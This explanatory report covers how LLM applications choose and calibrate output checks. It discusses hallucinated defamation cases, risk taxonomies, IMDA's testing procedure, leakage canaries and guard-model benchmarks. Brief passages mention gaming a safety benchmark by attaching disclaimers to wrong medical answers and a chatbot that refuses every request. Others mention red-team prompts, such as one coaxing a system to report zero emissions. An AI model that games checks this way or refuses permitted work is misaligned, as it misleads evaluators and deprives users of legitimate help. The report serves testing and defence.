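The audit also does not show what information a check would need for each category, so its count of output categories gives little idea of how many a check could apply by reading the output alone. Profanity and defamation both count as output, but a check can find a swear word in the answer alone and needs facts about a person to recognise defamation. Only about five of the 104 output categories concern false or inaccurate statements. These are Llama Guard's categories for defamation and elections, AILuminate's category for defamation, and two KORA categories, one of which covers hallucinations. Four output categories concern personal information, and none of their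 definitions mentions who will receive it.

### Three answers that are hard to classify

A false statement about a person can be a hallucination, an attack on a reputation and a misuse of personal data at the same time. The table applies each list's definitions to a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, an invented phone number that belongs to a stranger, and the clinic assistant's wrong fasting time. The publishers have not classified these answers, and some definitions can be read differently.

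| List | False murder conviction | Invented phone number | "Fast for 2 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation | Misinformation | Misinformation that causes material harm |
| NIST profile | Confabulation | Confabulation, perhaps data privacy | Confabulation |
| OWASP | Misinformation | Misinformation, perhaps sensitive information disclosure | Misinformation |
| AILuminate | Defamation | Privacy, if the number counts as sensitive | Specialised advice, unless it has a disclaimer |
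| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Defamation | Privacy, if the number counts as sensitive | Specialised advice |
| OpenAI moderation | Perhaps violence | None | None |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Perhaps violence | None | None |
| **Check that has to act** | Hallucination check with outside evidence | Comparison with the business's own record | Groundedness check with the clinic's leaflet |

### A false murder conviction

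Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority.

The complaint calls the reply defamatory but bases its legal argument on the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The principle requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen.

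A PII tagger would probably mark Holmen's name and town, as it would in a true biography. Masking them would help little, because the question already includes his name. OpenAI's category for violence might apply too, but it would apply equally to an accurate report of a real murder. Llama Guard's defamation category fits best, but applying it would require evidence that the accusation was false.

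A check could search for evidence of the conviction, but it would probably not find a page stating that Holmen had not murdered anyone. The accusation would be unsupported but not contradicted, so an operator who blocked only "verifiably false" statements, the standard in the AILuminate and Llama Guard definitions, might let it through. A better rule is to withhold serious accusations against named people unless a reliable source supports them.

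Sampling is more likely to have caught the error if ChatGPT did not repeat it consistently. *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other systems. If the story was equally unstable when Holmen asked, repeated samples would probably have disagreed. But the article also reports noyb's claim that other accounts could reproduce the false response, which would make sampling less useful. noyb released no evidence for this claim. It published only a screenshot of the reply, so Holmen's earlier messages may have influenced the reply.

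The original complaint argued that Norway's authority should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office appeared to deal mainly with sales. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead by June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case page.

Lawyers also disagree about whether data protection law covers every invented statement about a real person. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented its story about Holmen as fact. If he had asked for a crime novel with a villain of that name, the same sentences might have had a different legal status. A check would need to see the request to distinguish the two cases.

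Other people have relied on defamation law. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

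A Munich court found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). If the publishers are companies, the false claims would fall outside the defamation categories in Llama Guard and AILuminate, which protect only living people.

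### An invented phone number

Weidinger and colleagues' information hazards category covers true information that a model leaks or infers. Gemini gave out the phone number of Fernando, a Spanish engineer, as a business contact, and this definition makes those answers hard to classify. The answers may be leaks if the model copied the number, but they are misinformation if it invented the digits, and nobody has established which happened.

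Privacy categories do not clearly cover a wrong phone number presented as a pharmacy's. The output does not include Fernando's name, and such a number is not among AILuminate's examples of sensitive information. A pattern-based PII check would detect the number, but it would also detect the pharmacy's real number, which the user wants.

The application could instead look up the pharmacy in a trusted directory and withhold any number that differs from the one listed. This would work whether the model had memorised or invented the number, unless the directory listed Fernando's number by mistake.

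### Wrong medical advice

The three broader lists all treat "Fast for 2 hours" as false information. Weidinger and colleagues have a specific entry for falsehoods that cause material harm, and medicine is one of their examples. OWASP describes a similar case in which a company's inaccurate medical diagnosis chatbot harms patients. The company loses a lawsuit even though no attacker was involved.

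AILuminate and Llama Guard classify the reply as specialised advice whether or not it is correct. AILuminate accepts medical advice that includes a suitable disclaimer, and under its guidance, annotators should not judge accuracy. By AILuminate's rules, "Fast for 2 hours, but confirm this with your doctor" is acceptable and "Fast for 12 hours" is not, even if 12 hours is correct. A chatbot could therefore do well in this category by adding a disclaimer to every wrong answer.

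Llama Guard's definition covers medical advice in general, so blocking every answer with this label would make the clinic's assistant almost useless. The clinic could instead use the label to select answers for a groundedness check against its leaflets, and withhold the ones that fail.

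## Choosing the checks an application needs

The checks an application needs depend on what it does, whose data it can reach and who relies on it. IMDA's *Starter Kit*, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, gives a procedure for choosing them. The kit is a guide to testing whole applications, but a risk serious enough to test for will often need a check too.

### The procedure in the Starter Kit

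The kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that promotes AI testing, lists only four for IMDA's 2025 consultation draft, which did not include bias. A developer works through the risks in six steps.

1. List the common ways people will use the application.
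2. Ask which of the five risks apply to each use.
3. Judge whether each risk is material, for example because a bad answer could break the law, injure someone or damage the organisation's reputation.
4. Set a pass mark for each risk before testing.
5. Test the application's outputs. If the results are poor, test components such as the search system and the output filter separately.
6. Compare the results with the pass marks, read the failures and decide what to fix.

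For step 3, a developer can rate each risk by severity and likelihood. Severity is higher when the application is used in a field such as medicine, affects vulnerable people, is open to the public, or is connected to other systems. Likelihood is higher when nobody reviews the output, when there is too much of it to review properly, or when users can type anything.

IMDA calls the pass mark a threshold, but it is different from the score at which a check flags an answer. For example, a chatbot might pass its tests if 95% of its answers are safe, while its offensiveness check flags any answer scoring above 0.5. Setting the pass mark before testing stops a team from adjusting it to fit disappointing results. The team may change it later, but only with evidence and a written record.

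Step 5 can show why a filter failed. Suppose an insult reaches a user. If the filter scored it 0.02, the filter did not recognise the insult, and the developer may need a second filter. If the filter scored it 0.45, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to below 0.45 would catch it but also cause more false alarms.

### Two places to start

A developer can start with a full framework of AI risks, such as the NIST profile, and rate each risk for the application. IMDA calls this structured down-selection. IMDA's bottom-up approach instead starts with what matters most to the operator and the people affected, and considers regulations later. Down-selection gives more reassurance when the stakes are high. The bottom-up approach is often faster, but the operator may later have to justify what it left out.

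Organisations used both approaches in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The bank Standard Chartered narrowed down a framework for its tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients, while Changi Airport worked from the bottom up for its public chatbot.

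The resulting list can be short. CREX, a start-up, makes a platform that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices, purchase records and electricity bills. Other AI systems may use its reports to rank hotels. CREX's priorities were accurate reports and the trust of its clients and auditors, so it treated wrong emissions figures as its main risk. Its other key risks were leaks of customers' business data and manipulation, such as a prompt that makes the system report zero emissions. It did not include offensive content, and a toxicity filter would do little for CREX because a wrong emissions figure contains no offensive language.

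### Hard gates and comparative thresholds

For some kinds of failure, an application should pass testing only if it produces none. IMDA calls this pass mark a hard gate and recommends it for severe or irreversible harm, such as child sexual abuse material or content that promotes self-harm. Regulations can also set a pass mark.

An application that passes a hard gate may still fail in use. If it fails on a share p of prompts, and the failures are independent, the chance that n test prompts reveal no failure is

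(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 prompts is about 5%. A clean run of 100 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. A clean run of 1,600 lowers that limit to about 0.19%.

The formula gives about 92,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. A guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

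When there is no obvious absolute threshold, a developer can compare the application with people doing the same task, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version of the application. A hospital might require its summariser to omit important facts no more often than its doctors do. Comparative thresholds can be too lenient, however. If the summariser is compared only with its earlier version, a new version that misses as many allergies as the old one would pass.

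Litmus, a testing service that GovTech built for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall pass mark with individual checks that an application must pass. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers on subjects such as security, politics and specialised advice. By default, 95% of an application's answers must be safe, but agencies can adjust this threshold. IMDA explains that most users will not attempt sophisticated attacks, and that perhaps no application can resist every creative one.

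A chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still score 95%. If 200 of the prompts asked for specialised advice and all 80 failures were among them, it would have failed on 40% of those requests. Any answer that gives harmful advice or could mislead citizens therefore requires investigation, whatever the total score. The failure rate in ordinary use will probably be well below 5%, because few members of the public write prompts like these.

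### Why data leakage has no public benchmark

IMDA recommends AILuminate for testing undesirable content and is developing further benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia. Its entry for data leakage is "Not Applicable". Testers can ask almost any chatbot to praise violence, but asking for John Doe's address is a useful test only if the chatbot has access to it. Otherwise, a refusal doesn't show how well the system protects the addresses it does hold.

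AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes a data disclosure test for the earlier draft, which used 100 AILuminate privacy prompts. Version 1.0 does not list this test as a core benchmark. IMDA now says that the prompts do not test directly for leakage, although the results can indicate a risk.

Operators have to write their own tests. IMDA advises that most test prompts should ask for specific information that the application can access. An operator can also plant a canary phrase, an invented marker that should never appear in an answer. A clinic could create a fictional patient, Orla Quill, with an allergy to cobalt, and ask about her from an account without permission to view her record. If "cobalt" appears in the reply, the record has leaked. A text search would find that word but miss "a metal allergy", so someone should also read a sample of the replies.

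These tests should include legitimate requests, because a chatbot that refuses every request will leak no records but will be useless to the staff who need them.

### Whether internal use makes leakage a lesser concern

The kit's worked example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. IMDA identifies inaccuracy and bias as concerns, but suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts "could be less of a concern, since the app is internal facing".

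This is reasonable if all staff may see every record, because outsiders cannot question the chatbot and a leak would reach fewer people. But hospitals rarely give all staff that access. A receptionist may need appointment times but not diagnoses, and a nurse has no right to read about a colleague's treatment on another ward. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built therefore checks both the user's role and their connection with the patient.

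Fewer people are likely to see a leak from an internal application, but the application often has access to more sensitive data. Its output may also leave the organization, for example in a letter to a patient's employer.

Other parts of the kit support a stricter view. IMDA recommends testing whether the search component fetches documents the user is not allowed to see, and running a small leakage test even when the risk seems minor. In one of its case studies, data leakage was a critical concern for a manufacturer's employee chatbot. The testing firm Vulcan found that guardrails could pass in English and fail in Chinese, and recommended validating the access controls on each document.

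A hospital should treat data leakage from a chatbot as a significant risk unless everyone who uses the chatbot or reads its output has a right to see all the data it can fetch.

### How well generic categories fit local rules

A developer who wants to check for harmful content could install a guard model with its standard categories. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works under the rules of particular fields. They collected more than 150 policies covering eight fields, such as social media, finance and education, and used language models to extract over 1,000 rules. Models then wrote texts that broke each rule and similar texts that complied with it.

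The table shows results for five of the 19 guard systems. Each cell lists F1, then recall, both in percent.

| Guard system | Social media messaging | GDPR | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 / 54.8 | 6.0 / 3.4 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 33.5 / 23.1 | 83.5 / 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 / 85.1 | 66.4 / 90.2 | 86.5 / 77.1 | 69.4 / 65.2 | 80.2 / 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 / 81.6 | 78.2 / 87.8 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 80.0 / 84.4 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
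| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 / 29.6 | 7.2 / 4.6 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 18.2 / 12.6 | 51.3 / 51.9 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 20.2 / 12.7 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 1.8 | 3.3 / 1.8 |

Llama Guard 4 caught about three-quarters of the cybersecurity violations but only 3% of the GDPR violations. Azure's service caught none of the financial violations, because none of its four categories covers financial misconduct. Results also varied within a single policy. On Instagram's rules, the 19 systems averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

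F1 alone can be misleading. On NVIDIA's rules for staff conduct, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.49 against 0.20) but did little better than guessing. It flagged 48% of the texts that broke the rules and 46% of those that complied, while the 8B version flagged 12% and 0.4%, respectively. Kang and colleagues cite the smaller model's higher average F1 across all fields as evidence that small guard models can outperform large ones. The NVIDIA results suggest that some of this advantage comes from indiscriminate flagging.

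The two Granite Guardian models offer a more useful trade-off on the same rules. The 3B version caught 88% of violations and wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable texts, while the 5B version caught 76% and wrongly flagged 5%. An employer that blocked every flagged text would probably prefer the 5B version.

Kang and colleagues ran the systems with their default settings, so the results do not show how well a guard model would perform if given the relevant policy. The texts were machine-written, and many were posts or requests, not chatbot answers. Most of the policies came from Western institutions and global platforms, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how these systems would perform under other countries' rules.

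One such case in the pilot was Fourtitude's customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. One of the company's priorities was to avoid offending the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, and its testing firm, AIDX, wrote attacks for that setting. Across the pilot, testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to test content safety in public-facing applications, and 13 of the 17 teams had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. The AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what practitioners chose to test but not how often the applications failed.

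### Three applications

The following applications and pass marks are invented, but they show how the same procedure can lead to different checks.

A housing department's chatbot uses the department's web pages to answer the public's questions about benefits. Hallucination is the most serious risk, because a wrong deadline could leave a family without rent money and many users could not recognise the mistake. Insults or party-political remarks would also be damaging, because the chatbot represents a public body. The department has removed most of the leakage risk by giving the chatbot no access to claimants' files. It may also want to block irrelevant questions, but GovTech warns that simple classifiers reject many valid ones too.

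If a hospital uses a tool to summarise patients' records for doctors, a summary can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. A groundedness check cannot detect an omission when the record supports every remaining sentence, so IMDA recommends also testing summaries for completeness. It suggests measuring their length too, because a word-for-word copy of the record would score perfectly on both groundedness and completeness.

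Changi General Hospital took part in the pilot with a tool that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve compared the facts the tool extracted with a correct version, and used a medical guideline's fixed decision rules to work out what recommendation those facts implied. The AI Verify Foundation notes that one missing fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, could make an otherwise good summary unacceptable.

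A tool that helps novelists write crime stories is meant to invent things, so hallucination matters less. IMDA similarly says that hallucination in a poetry app would probably have little impact. A PII tagger would mask the characters' names and addresses. The tool still needs a content check, but one that accepts murder and abusive dialogue.

| Application and check | Evidence the check needs | Pass mark in testing | Response to a flag |
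|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits chatbot:** groundedness | Current benefit rules | No wrong amounts or deadlines; 98% of other answers supported | Withhold the claim and link to the official page |
| **Benefits chatbot:** offensive or partisan content | Conduct policy and the conversation | 95% safe on hostile prompts; no encouragement of self-harm | Replace the answer |
| **Benefits chatbot:** personal data | List of the department's published contact details | No private contact details disclosed | Mask the detail |
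| **Hospital summariser:** groundedness and completeness | Full record and a list of facts to include | No wrong or missing allergies or doses; other errors no more common than in doctors' summaries | Show the source beside a doubtful sentence; add missing facts |
| **Hospital summariser:** access before retrieval | Doctor's role and assigned patients | No unauthorised record released | Refuse and log the request |
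| **Hospital summariser:** offensive content | Record and the hospital's policy | No added insults in a small test; all relevant quotations kept | Show the sentence to the doctor |
| **Fiction tool:** prohibited content | Content policy and the whole scene | No sexual content involving children; at most 1% of acceptable scenes blocked | Block the passage |
| **Fiction tool:** real people | Names the writer has marked as real, and reliable sources | No unsupported accusations of serious crime | Ask the writer to change the name |
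| **Fiction tool:** groundedness | None | None | No check |

The three responses to offensive content differ because blocking it does more harm in some applications than in others. The benefits chatbot loses little by replacing an insult. The hospital could lose medically important information if a filter removed a patient's threat of violence or suicide from a summary, so the doctor should see the sentence. The novelist needs to include abusive dialogue, so the company sets a limit on wrongly blocked scenes as well as a hard gate.

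The hospital also needs an exception to its access rule, because an emergency doctor may have to treat a patient not yet assigned to them. The system could allow access if the doctor gives a reason, and the hospital could review those cases afterwards.

False alarms from the benefits chatbot's three checks add up, so the department should also set a limit on the total share of good answers they interrupt.

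### Harms that are not on the list

A checklist can miss harms that its writers didn't think of. The fiction tool could pass every test in the table and still reproduce a page of someone else's novel, because copyright is not one of IMDA's five risks. None of the lists that Egal and Taskin audited covered the child who needed a follow-up question. A longer list would reduce this problem, but no list will cover every harm.

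Monitoring and incident review can find some of the others. IMDA recommends retesting on a regular schedule, after significant changes to the application, and when user feedback reveals subjects the original tests missed. The pilot report also suggests looking for cases where people ignore or overrule the output. For example, if doctors keep deleting the same kind of sentence from summaries, the hospital should find out why.

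Suppose a tenant tells the benefits chatbot that bailiffs are coming tomorrow and asks when the next payment is due. The chatbot gives the correct date and ignores the bailiffs. After a complaint, staff read the conversation and decide the chatbot should have given an emergency contact. They search the logs for similar messages, add the case to the tests, and write a rule for messages that mention eviction. They also add this harm to the department's list, since the original five risks did not cover it.

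This works only if someone notices the problem. Tenants may not know that the chatbot should have told them about emergency help, and people whose data leaks into someone else's conversation may never find out. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of answers, including ones that no check flagged.

Reading random samples is a slow way to find rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 causes an unlisted harm and staff read 200 answers a week, they have an 18% chance of seeing an example in the first week and an 86% chance within ten weeks. In those ten weeks, a service that gives 10,000 answers a week would produce about 100 harmful ones. A housing department could still contact tenants who missed out on emergency help, but a hospital could not undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to the wrong person.
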